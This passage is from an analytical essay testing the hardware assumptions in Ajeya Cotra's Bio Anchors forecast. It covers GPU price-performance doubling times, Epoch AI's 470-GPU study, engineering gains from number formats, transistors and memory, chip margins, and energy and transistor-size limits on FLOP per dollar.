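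Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, answered Barnett in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He complained that Barnett had not proposed an alternative path for hardware, beyond noting that the doubling time had recently been closer to 3.5 years. This seems a little unfair, since Barnett did say what rate he expected. More convincingly, Karnofsky noted that Cotra's report already included a conservative case with a doubling time of 3.5 years and a much lower ceiling. He also expected slow progress in general hardware to lead developers to put more effort into chips specialized for particular tasks.

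A commenter under Barnett's post had made a similar argument in more detail. The forecast depends on the price of computation for large AI training runs, which can fall faster than the price of computing in general. The commenter thought that chips designed for AI, better networking between them and number formats with fewer bits might keep the AI trend ahead for perhaps ten years, though not permanently. Heim noted in the comments that EleutherAI, a group that trained the open language model GPT-NeoX-20B, had said the connections between its chips were the bottleneck. Faster connections would have let the same chips do more training per hour without changing their advertised speed.

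Bergal's data support this reply for the years just before the report, when a tenfold improvement in price-performance took 17 years for 32-bit operations but only about five for the operations that neural networks use most. They also support the commenter's doubt that this advantage could last, because it comes from a series of one-time gains. If AI-specific improvements are worth a factor of ten in total and arrive over ten years, they shorten a general doubling time of 3.5 years to an AI doubling time of about 1.6 years for that decade. Averaged over 50 years, the same gain shortens it only to 2.8 years. The reply can therefore justify a doubling time of 2.5 years or less until the 2030s, but Cotra still needed her argument from the longer trend for the later decades.

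Others chose slower rates than Cotra. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assumed a doubling every four years in its central case, with a range from a doubling every two years to no improvement. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, forecast prices for 2024 and 2050 that imply a halving every 4.1 years, according to Hadshar. Some expected prices to fall tenfold per decade, and one team thought they might return to the older trends of a tenfold fall every eight or four years. The superforecasters were predicting the lowest price for a widely used processor, so they did not account for efficiency gains specific to machine learning. Part of their disagreement with Cotra therefore comes from predicting a different quantity.

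### The test with 470 GPUs

Later in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the first large test of the 2.5-year figure. They merged Median Group's data on 223 GPUs with other researchers' data on 413, and removed duplicates and near-identical versions of the same product. They also dropped GPUs from before 2006, because those were not yet suited to general computation and most of their data sheets had no FLOP/s figure to check against. This left 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted one line to all 470 models and then separate lines to smaller groups.

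| Sample | GPUs | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval | Contains 2.5? | Contains 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 32 bits | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | yes | no |
| Used in machine learning, 32 bits | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | yes | no |
| Best value in each month, 32 bits | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | no | yes |
| All with 16-bit data | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 | yes | yes |

The machine learning sample consists of GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known models. Its faster rate may reflect changes in which GPUs researchers chose more than improvements in hardware. The older GPUs offered average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available, as would happen if laboratories had larger budgets and chose their chips more carefully. Switching from average chips to the best ones is a one-time gain, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered a two-year doubling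 time too aggressive as an estimate of hardware progress. The sample also had only 26 GPUs, and its difference from the full sample was not statistically significant.

The best-value sample contains the GPU with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, so it most closely matches the AI Impacts studies of the cheapest hardware. Its doubling time of 2.95 years is significantly longer than that of the full sample. The best chips gained 0.102 orders of magnitude a year and the average chip gained 0.122, so the gap between them narrowed by about a factor of two over 15 years. Some of the improvement in the full sample therefore came from ordinary GPUs catching up with the best bargains, which cannot go on forever. The best-value rate is the better historical rate for a buyer who always looks for the lowest price per FLOP. Neither sample fits very well for a buyer who needs thousands of data-center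 GPUs with fast connections, because the best bargain may be a gaming card that is unsuitable for that use.

Even the best-value trend is faster than what AI Impacts had found. Several differences in the data could contribute. AI Impacts discarded an apparent steep fall in prices before late 2007 because it suspected missing data, whereas Epoch AI's series starts in 2006 and also includes the chips of 2020 and 2021. Bergal's preferred series used shop prices and began in 2011. In her more comparable launch-price series, which began in 2007, price-performance doubled every 3.8 years. The remaining gap of almost a year is a fair measure of how much the doubling time can change when careful people choose slightly different data.

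The 16-bit result also differs from Bergal's. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit trends. They suspected that Bergal's much faster rate for fused multiply-adds came from tracking only record-setting chips, which left her with nine data points. But their own interval for the 16-bit doubling time runs from 1.7 to 3.6 years, which includes both Cotra's rate and the one Barnett preferred. With so little data, their failure to find a difference is weak evidence that the trends are the same.

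Missing prices do not seem to have distorted the overall result. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had speeds for 1,848 GPUs, many without a price, and speed alone grew at almost the same rate in this larger group. They also compared their trends with "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs get 25 times faster every five years. That means a doubling every 1.1 years, which they concluded was much faster than actual progress over the period as a whole.

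The study's result was closer to Cotra's assumption than to Barnett's. Barnett had expected newer data to show a doubling time even longer than 3.5 years, but the full sample gave 2.46 years. If that was the recent rate, Cotra's forecast assumed that progress would continue at about the same pace, with little unexplained speed-up. She was partly lucky, since she too had believed that the recent doubling time was three to four years, and she reached 2.5 only by giving weight to the older trend. The result for the best-value GPUs supports her less, because its interval just excludes 2.5 years and just includes 3.5. A forecaster who cared only about the cheapest FLOP could therefore reasonably have chosen three years. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, rates her estimate of growth in FLOP per dollar as "pretty close" to what happened.

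Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called a doubling time below two years or above three "implausible given the data". The full sample supports this claim, but it is too strong for the other samples, whose intervals extend beyond those limits. Even the full sample's interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because manufacturers sell many GPU models based on the same chip design. The sample's 470 models therefore amount to far fewer than 470 independent observations of progress.

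The intervals also measure only how well a line fits past data. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote that they were not trying to project future prices, and a line fitted to 15 years of data cannot establish how long the trend will last. Cotra's path runs for 75 years, five times the length of their record. Her objection to extrapolating one slow decade over a much longer period applies equally to their result, even though that result agrees with her number.

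The study also could not determine whether chips built for AI would improve faster than others. The data included no TPUs, and many of the GPUs were made for games. Speeds were theoretical peaks at 32-bit precision, so the main trend left out most of the gain from Tensor Cores. It also excluded networking and utilization. A forecaster who expects AI chips to beat the general trend has to consider how engineers could improve them and how much each improvement might add.

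## Checking the doubling time against possible engineering gains

A forecaster can also derive a doubling time by listing the ways computation could still get cheaper, estimating how much each is worth and multiplying the estimates. This method doesn't require fitting a line to past prices, but it depends on how well the forecaster understands chips, which Cotra considered a weak point of her report.

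Her appendix contains such a list for roughly the two decades after 2020. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes it, and Hadshar quotes the part on chip design.

| Source of improvement | Gain | Needs progress to slow first? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, more efficient transistors | 3× | no |
| Less data movement | 3× | no |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2× | no |
| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2× | yes |
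| Longer useful life of hardware | 2× | yes |
| Economies of scale, specialization and optimization | 2× | yes |

The product of the listed gains is 144, or 7.2 doublings, which over 20 years means one doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra's assumed doubling time of 2.5 years would give a 256-fold improvement over that period, so the list falls short by less than a factor of two, or about two years of progress. Since every entry is a round guess, the two figures agree about as well as anyone could expect.

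But half of the entries are savings that arise only once chip design changes more slowly. Heim writes that hardware will "first get better and then get cheaper". When new chips stop making old ones obsolete, manufacturers can sell the same design for longer and buyers can keep it for longer. Without these three entries, the gain is 18-fold, or a doubling every 4.8 years. The list therefore best supports the claim that prices would keep falling for a while even if engineering progress slowed. It is weaker support for a steady doubling time of 2.5 years, because a forecaster cannot assume both rapid progress and the savings that come from slower progress at the same time.

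The sources of improvement in Cotra's list also differ from those of the past. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that transistor size and the number of processor cores explain almost all the growth in their 32-bit speed. In Cotra's list, transistors account for only 22% of the doublings. The other sources had contributed much less to the general trend, so a forecaster needs to check each one separately.

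### Narrower numbers

The move to 8-bit numbers is the clearest success, because they need smaller multiplying circuits and less data to be moved. Cotra expected the whole sixfold gain from chip design within five to ten years. Nvidia's H100 offered 8-bit arithmetic for neural networks in 2022, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did most of the arithmetic for training its V3 model at 8 bits in 2024. In the slides *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), gives the training speed of a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as 720 quadrillion FLOP/s, or 10 quadrillion per GPU. This is the chip's 8-bit speed, so Nvidia was already treating 8 bits as the normal format for training.

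Cotra's list stops at 8 bits, but Blackwell chips also support 4-bit arithmetic. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters mostly at 4 bits, with results close to those of an 8-bit run. If the largest developers do the same, they gain another factor of up to two that she did not count.

Number formats have already done a great deal for AI chips. Dally's slides show the speed of a single Nvidia chip at inference, meaning running a finished model, growing about 5,000-fold from 2012 to 2024. He divides the gain into these parts:

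| Source | Gain, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× |
| More chip area | 2× |

Number formats account for five of the roughly twelve doublings. Two of the other entries are of little use in forecasting training prices, because training seldom benefits from sparsity and buyers normally pay for extra chip area.

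The latest step in this series depended even more on number formats. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reports Dally's earlier figure of a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, ending with the H100. The top advertised speed of the B200, a Blackwell GPU, is five times the H100's. Dally's updated factors imply that the move to 4 bits doubled the speed, using twice the silicon doubled it again, and a better manufacturing process multiplied it by only about 1.2. The B200's top advertised speed, 20 quadrillion FLOP/s, is eight times its ordinary 16-bit speed.

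Gains from lowering numerical precision run out quickly. Going from 16 bits to one takes only four halvings, so if each halving doubles the speed, the maximum gain is a factor of 16. Developers have already used one halving and begun on another. Each halving also makes training harder. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 2-bit number only four, so engineers have to store extra scaling factors and keep sensitive steps at higher precision. If a fifth of the arithmetic has to stay at 16 bits, doing the rest at 4 bits makes the whole run 2.5 times as fast instead of four times.

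A forecast that counts the full gain also assumes that a 4-bit operation contributes as much to training as a 16-bit one. If a model needs more training to make up for the lost precision, the forecaster has to raise the training requirement. Extending the 2012–2024 trend another 12 years would require five more doublings from number formats, but at most two remain below 4 bits.

### Circuits built for neural networks

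Heim thought specialization might go much further than Cotra's list. His example was Bitcoin mining, where chips built for a single calculation are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose ones. AI has a large enough market to pay for such chips, but its methods keep changing and no single calculation covers them all. He expected that dedicated chips could bring orders of magnitude of progress if the field settled on one kind of model.

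Dally's figures suggest that Nvidia's GPUs have already captured most of this gain for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. For each instruction, a chip uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode the instruction and collect the numbers. The arithmetic in a plain 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is about 20 times as large. A Tensor Core instruction does a whole block of multiplications, which reduces the overhead to 22% of the arithmetic energy. Eliminating the remaining overhead would reduce the total energy for these operations by less than a fifth. Cotra's reference chip, the V100, already had Tensor Cores, so most of the 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions came before her forecast began.

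But that calculation covers only the energy used in one kind of operation, and a GPU also devotes chip area to features that neural networks rarely need. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a specialized design called Galileo that omits many of them. In its modeling, Galileo could outperform both the A100 and the H100 despite using an older manufacturing process with much larger transistors. Nobody has shown this with a commercial chip, but the result makes it hard to argue that specialization has no gains left. Dally himself expects about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined.

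### Transistors

Transistors have improved in less than ten years about as much as Cotra expected them to in 20. But the cost per transistor has almost stopped falling. *Defying Moore* collects estimates for successive manufacturing processes, which the industry names by a nominal size in nanometers. Its reference point is 12 nanometers, the process Nvidia used for the V100. The A100 uses 7 nanometers and the H100 uses 5.

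| Process | Price of a wafer | Cost per transistor | Area per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A 3-nanometer process fits over 50% more transistors into the same area than a 5-nanometer process. But the wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, costs so much more that each transistor is only 4% cheaper.

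Smaller transistors are also faster, so the article estimates their total effect on AI work. It divides the running time of a program into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) and by waiting. Going from 12 to 3 nanometers makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, does nothing for memory bandwidth and shortens the waiting somewhat, here by a factor of about 2.6. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% waiting,

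**speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9**

This almost matches Cotra's factor of three. The model is probably a little optimistic, since it predicted that the A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured figure was 2.1. It also compares chips of equal size, not equal price. This matters less for AI chips because their cost rises by less than the wafer price. The processor itself makes up less than 15% of the cost of producing a B200, so a 24% rise in the wafer price, as between 5 and 3 nanometers, would add only about 3% to that cost.

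Memory is the limiting factor in the formula. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no waiting, this program would run less than four times as fast. Moving from 5 to 3 nanometers raises the article's estimate for language models only from 2.6 to 2.9, although peak speed per area could grow by more than 70%.

### Moving data

Cotra expected the largest gain from chip design to come from moving data less. She wrote that communication accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU. She relied here on the view of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, who understood that chip designers were increasing the amount of arithmetic per unit of communication. If they went further, for example by placing memory closer to the processor, communication costs could fall to about the level of arithmetic costs, cutting the total to about a third.

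The factor of three looks slightly high given her own numbers. If arithmetic makes up 20% to 30% of the cost and communication falls to the same level, the new total is 40% to 60% of the old one, which is a 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold gain. A threefold gain would require communication to cost less than arithmetic.

Chips have moved in the direction Christiano described. A table in slides from Stanford shows that the 16-bit speed of Google's TPUs rose fiftyfold from the second generation to the seventh, while memory bandwidth rose twelvefold. The newest TPU therefore performs about 310 operations per byte read from memory, compared with about 77 for the second generation. Nvidia's recent chips show less of a change. By Dean's figures, discussed below, the B200 has 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of the H100 and 2.4 times as much memory.

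The saving Cotra expected has not occurred, and the share of cost she expected to shrink has grown. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* lists $2,900 for the high-bandwidth memory next to the processor and $1,100 for the packaging that connects the parts. Across chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor stayed at 13% to 14%. Cotra may have drawn the line between communication and arithmetic differently, since part of the processor also stores and moves data.

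Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds that, across 47 accelerators, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four. To keep the processor busy, designers have to buy more memory for each chip.

Some companies have tried Cotra's suggestion of localized memory. Groq and Cerebras build it directly into the processor, and according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Groq's chip moves 150 terabytes a second, more than 15 times as much as a B200. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of chip area, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that its cells have nearly stopped shrinking even as other transistors continue to. Companies that rely on it therefore gain less from each new manufacturing process.

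Most of the factor of three is thus still available, if someone finds a cheaper way to supply the data. Hadshar quotes a related suggestion from forecasters in the 2022 tournament, that advertised FLOP/s might level off while better memory kept raising the speed that programs achieve. A price series based on peak speed would not show that progress.

### Margins and product cycles

Cotra assumes that chip companies will eventually spend less on research per chip sold, and that competition will make them pass on the saving. So far, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has instead risen, from 62% in its 2020 financial year to 75% in 2025. Customers went from paying 2.6 times the production cost to paying four times. If production costs had stayed the same, this alone would have made computation about 50% more expensive.

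Margins on the leading AI chips are higher still. SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the H100 above 85%, and Epoch AI estimates about 80% for the B200, which implies a price of roughly $32,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* gives a consistent range of $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI cautions that Nvidia's actual margin is probably lower, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems with lower margins.

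Product cycles have not lengthened either. Nvidia took about three years to replace the V100 with the A100, but only about two for each of the next two generations. It now also releases improved versions in between, such as the H200 and Blackwell Ultra, which Epoch AI's hardware data date to November 2024 and August 2025. Research costs per chip can still fall if sales grow fast enough, and Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that the total area of AI chips produced nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024. With margins this high, any such saving has gone to the chip companies rather than their customers.

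High margins leave room for prices to fall. If competition reduced an 80% margin to 60%, the chip's price would halve, which equals the whole gain that Cotra assigned to research costs. The effect on the total cost of training would be smaller, since accelerators make up only 44% of hardware and energy costs in the estimates by Cottier and colleagues. Halving accelerator costs alone would increase FLOP per dollar by 28%.

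Developers who design their own chips can already avoid some of Nvidia's margin. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google spent $22,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. He attributes the difference to Google's TPUs. A forecaster who starts from Google's costs should not count a large future gain from shrinking margins, because Google already has much of that gain.

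The gain from longer hardware life follows from the ownership formula of Cottier and colleagues. If chips improved half as fast, they would lose about half as much value per hour, and FLOP per dollar would double. But this gain happens only once, while the slowdown continues. If the doubling time lengthened from 2.5 years to five, the longer useful life would make up for the first five years of slower progress. After that, computation would be more expensive than it would have been without the slowdown. With a new generation of chips every two years, little of this gain can have appeared yet.

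Electricity limits all three savings that depend on slower progress, because longer product cycles and cheaper manufacturing don't reduce a chip's power use. If energy is 9% of the cost, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, cutting the other 91% by a factor of eight leaves about 20% of the original cost, a gain of 4.9 instead of eight. The total gain from all the listed improvements is then 88-fold instead of 144-fold, or a doubling every 3.1 years. This assumes that the technical improvements, which contribute 18-fold, reduce energy per operation as much as they reduce hardware cost.

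### Performance per chip area

Another breakdown separates what engineers achieve from what sellers charge:

**FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per mm² of chip × mm² of chip per dollar**

Dean's forecast, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that chip speed per unit area grows 1.35-fold a year, doubling every 2.3 years. He compares Nvidia's H100, which performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, with its later Rubin chip, which he expected to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 2.4 times the chip area. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit area in three years. For the step from the B200 to Rubin, he attributes a factor of 1.7 to TSMC's newer manufacturing process and only 1.1 to improvements other than chip size.

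Dean takes the rate from a historical trend calculated by Epoch AI, but that trend seems to measure something else. Epoch AI's current figure of 36% a year at 16 bits is for the speed of a whole chip, and chips have become larger. In another Epoch AI summary, raw operations grow by only about 20% a year, and Tensor Cores and narrower number formats add to that.

A direct comparison of chips is nevertheless consistent with the rate. The V100 of 2017 and the H100 of 2022 have almost the same area, about 815 square millimeters, but the H100 is eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The B200 of late 2024 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, with twice the area. Speed per area therefore grew about tenfold in a little over seven years, or by a factor of 1.35 to 1.4 a year. Transistor density grew about 4.5-fold from the 12-nanometer to the 5-nanometer process, so density accounts for roughly two-thirds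 of the doublings in speed per area.

Dally's breakdown gives nearly the same rate, but most of the gain comes from complex instructions rather than manufacturing. His factors for the two multiply to 37.5 over 12 years, again a factor of about 1.35 a year. His period starts before Tensor Cores existed, so it includes their introduction. The gains from instructions and manufacturing are also hard to separate, because Tensor Cores use transistors that denser manufacturing made room for.

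Most of the gain came before 2023. From the H100 to the B200, which use closely related TSMC processes, speed per area rose by only a quarter in about two years. Chip area has also become more expensive. At the prices Huang mentioned, a B200 costs three to four times as much as the $10,000 V100 and has twice the area, so each square millimeter costs 1.5 to 2 times as much. This increase offsets part of the engineering gain, though some of the extra money pays for much more memory.

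The next process will not help as much as earlier ones did. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's 2-nanometer technology increases density by a factor of just over 1.15 and speed by 15% at the same power. The combined gain is a factor of about 1.3, or one year of progress at Dean's rate, but TSMC has recently taken two to three years to introduce each new process. Chip designers would have to make up the difference to maintain that rate.

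## Deciding when progress slows and where it stops

No doubling time can hold forever, so a forecast that runs to 2100 needs a point where the trend ends. Cotra capped price-performance at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. From her starting value of 4 × 10¹⁷, this ceiling allows a 2.5-million-fold improvement, or about 21 doublings. At one doubling every 2.5 years, the trend would reach the ceiling around 2078. With her higher starting value from 2022 and the same ceiling, it would get there around 2070.

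The ceiling hardly matters at slower rates of progress. With a doubling time of 3.5 years, the original path would reach it only in 2099. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament started from 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 and expected a halving every 4.1 years. That path would reach the ceiling around 2108.

*Transformative AI and Compute* notes that Cotra allows about half as many factors of ten as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. This matches Muehlhauser and Rieber's data on instructions per second, which AI Impacts summarizes as 14.2 factors of ten in 74 years, or about 11.5 in 60 years. AI Impacts found a slower rate for FLOP/s, a factor of ten every 7.7 years, which gives only 7.8 factors of ten in 60 years. Cotra's ceiling is about four-fifths of that, so it looks rather less cautious by this measure.

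Cotra's list of engineering gains cannot justify the ceiling. The gains add up to a 144-fold improvement over the two decades after 2020, or a little over two factors of ten, while the ceiling is seven factors of ten above the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that her path implies for 2020. The list ends around 2040, which is also when she thought her forecast became much less certain. According to Hadshar, Cotra relied for the remaining improvement on unknown unknowns and on new technologies such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run disagreement between Cotra and the superforecasters to their different views of how likely such technologies were to make computing much cheaper.

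Cotra told Filan that she would be very excited to see someone work out "where hardware progress will tap out", and when and why.

### The shape of the slowdown

*Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's price path as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. If E is the value that the exponential trend would have reached and C is the ceiling, an ordinary logistic curve gives approximately

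**FLOP per dollar = E × C ÷ (E + C)**

In 2040, the ceiling lowers the result by less than 0.01%. By 2070, the curve is still only 10% below the exponential trend. In 2078, the trend E equals the ceiling C, and the curve is at half the ceiling. By 2086, it has reached 90% of the ceiling. A curve of this kind therefore slows very little for 45 years, and nearly all of the slowdown then happens within two decades.

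Progress could also slow gradually, for example with the rate of improvement proportional to the number of factors of ten left below the ceiling. With the same starting value, initial rate and ceiling, FLOP per dollar would then be 1.7 times lower than on Cotra's path in 2040 and 13 times lower in 2060. By 2100 it would reach about 2.8 × 10²², a factor of 36 below the ceiling. A forecaster therefore has to choose how progress slows as well as those three values.

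Computer memory offers some evidence about how hardware progress slows. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits its author's earlier claim that hardware trends stop suddenly because of physical constraints. The memory cells built into processors did stop shrinking suddenly. Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) suddenly began improving much more slowly, but have improved fairly steadily since. Neither case looks much like a smooth curve. A sudden change to a slower rate may be a better model, though its timing is harder to predict.

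### The electricity bill

Even free chips need electricity. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2 × 10⁷ joules. To get 10²⁴ FLOP out of that, a computer would have to perform

**10²⁴ ÷ (7.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule**

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and draws 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Reaching the ceiling would therefore require chips about 10,000 times as efficient as an H100, even if the chips, building and cooling were free. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, they would have to be 20,000 times as efficient.

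An H100 running at full speed on the cheaper electricity would deliver about 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar if the chip were free. Cotra's original path passes that value in 2045. After that, the electricity to run an H100 would cost more than doing the same computation on the newer hardware the path assumes.

For now, electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compare the $30,000 price of an H100 in August 2023 with about $3,000 for five years of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If the chip became free, computation per dollar would rise elevenfold, which is about one of the 6.4 orders of magnitude that Cotra allows. The rest would require chips that use less energy per operation.

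At its past rate of improvement, energy efficiency would rise fast enough for Cotra's path. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, and GPUs have recently improved at about the slower rate. A 10,000-fold gain at that rate takes 36 years, so counting from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would become efficient enough around 2058, two decades before Cotra's path requires it. This projection depends on whether physics allows the trend to continue that long.

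### How efficient can transistors get?

The best-known physical limit is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. It is proportional to temperature and is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27 °C. At the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, each operation can use up to 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, enough to erase about 25,000 bits. A 16-bit multiplication needs far fewer erasures, so Landauer's limit alone does not rule out reaching the ceiling.

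Real transistors need more energy than the minimum because random heat would otherwise flip too many bits. They also have to charge the wires that connect them. Ho and colleagues estimate how far both costs could fall in CMOS, the transistor technology that nearly all of today's chips use:

**energy per FLOP = energy per switch × switches + wire capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²**

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up per volt. The estimates are for 4-bit arithmetic, to get an optimistic limit.

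| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | earlier estimates for ordinary transistors |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | from a tenth of today's value up to today's |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing between transistors |
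| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V today |

The low figure of 30 switches assumes that only a tenth of the multiplier's transistors change state in each operation. The high figure assumes that they all do, and that the rest of the chip needs ten times as many transistors to control the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues find roughly that much overhead when they compare an H100 with a bare 16-bit multiplier.

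The energy lost in wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce it by a factor of 49. In theory, transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues think that correcting the resulting errors would use up most of the saving. Other researchers they cite put the practical minimum at 0.2 or even 0.5 volts. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage, the current that flows while a transistor is idle, because newer transistor designs have made it very small.

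They then draw random values from these ranges many times, which gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. To convert this to 16 bits, they divide by 16, because the circuit for a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

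The table below applies the same conversion to 8 bits and assumes that the whole dollar is spent on electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. The last column treats the uncertainty as a bell curve in orders of magnitude.

| Number format | Central limit, FLOP per joule | FLOP per dollar | Shortfall from 10²⁴ | Chance that CMOS could reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10²³ | 3× | about 25% |
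| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10²² | 12× | about 6% |
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10²² | 47× | about 1% |

Cotra's starting value counts 16-bit operations, so the last row is the fairest comparison unless 4-bit operations prove as useful in training. Cheaper electricity could also close the gap, but at 16 bits, electricity would have to cost about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues note that energy prices have fallen far more slowly than hardware prices.

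Dividing by 16 may lower the limit too much, since the energy needed to move a number grows in proportion to its bits, not to their square. Most of the other simplifications make the limit too high. It is based on wire lengths inside an arithmetic unit, but reading from memory involves much longer wires. Chips that run at very low voltage are also slow, so a developer would need many more of them, and the table leaves out their cost.

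If half the budget goes to electricity, the 16-bit limit is about 10²² FLOP per dollar. A forecaster who does not want to count on a new kind of computer should use a ceiling near that value, with a range of perhaps 2 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²². This ceiling is a hundred times lower than Cotra's, but her original path would not reach it until about 2061, so the energy limit gives little reason to change her forecast for earlier years.

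### A limit from transistor size

Epoch AI's model of GPU performance gives a much earlier end date. It extends past trends in the number of processor cores and the nominal size of the manufacturing process until both reach a limit. The process can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometers, which is close to the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum that Epoch AI bases on the GPUs with the fewest transistors per core so far. In the median run, the best GPUs reach the size limit in 2030 and the core limit in 2033. Their 32-bit speed levels off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, five to fifty times that of an A100.

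Epoch AI converts this to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, but it seems not to have divided by the price of the GPU. Three years contain about 10⁸ seconds, so 10²² to 10²³ is the total number of operations that one GPU performs. Per dollar, that range would be only 10 to 100 times below Cotra's ceiling, but dividing by a GPU price of $10,000 gives 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic made the V100 eight times as fast, and the same gain here would raise the result to roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. Cotra's original path passes through that range between 2037 and 2045.

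This limit would rule out most of the progress in her forecast if it were firm, but the "size" in the model is largely a marketing label. According to Ho and colleagues, neighboring transistor gates on a 3-nanometer process are about 48 nanometers apart, and an industry roadmap projects that this distance will fall only to 38 nanometers by 2037. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem but replies that process names and the smallest real dimensions have historically shrunk together. That is true, but a label of 0.7 does not show that any part of the transistor has reached the size of an atom. The roadmap suggests that shrinking will become too difficult and nearly stop while most dimensions are still far above that limit.

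The model also leaves out stacked chips and any fall in prices after speeds level off. In reply to a reader of Epoch AI's study, the researchers wrote that they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate. Their date of around 2033 is therefore best read as a warning about progress from shrinking transistors, which other sources of progress would then have to replace.

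The energy estimate allows for faster chips than the size model does. At 207 times the efficiency of an H100, a 700-watt chip could perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits, at least 25 times the size model's top speed after the same conversion. So designers may run out of ways to fit more arithmetic onto a chip long before they reach the lowest possible energy per operation.

### What a new technology would have to supply

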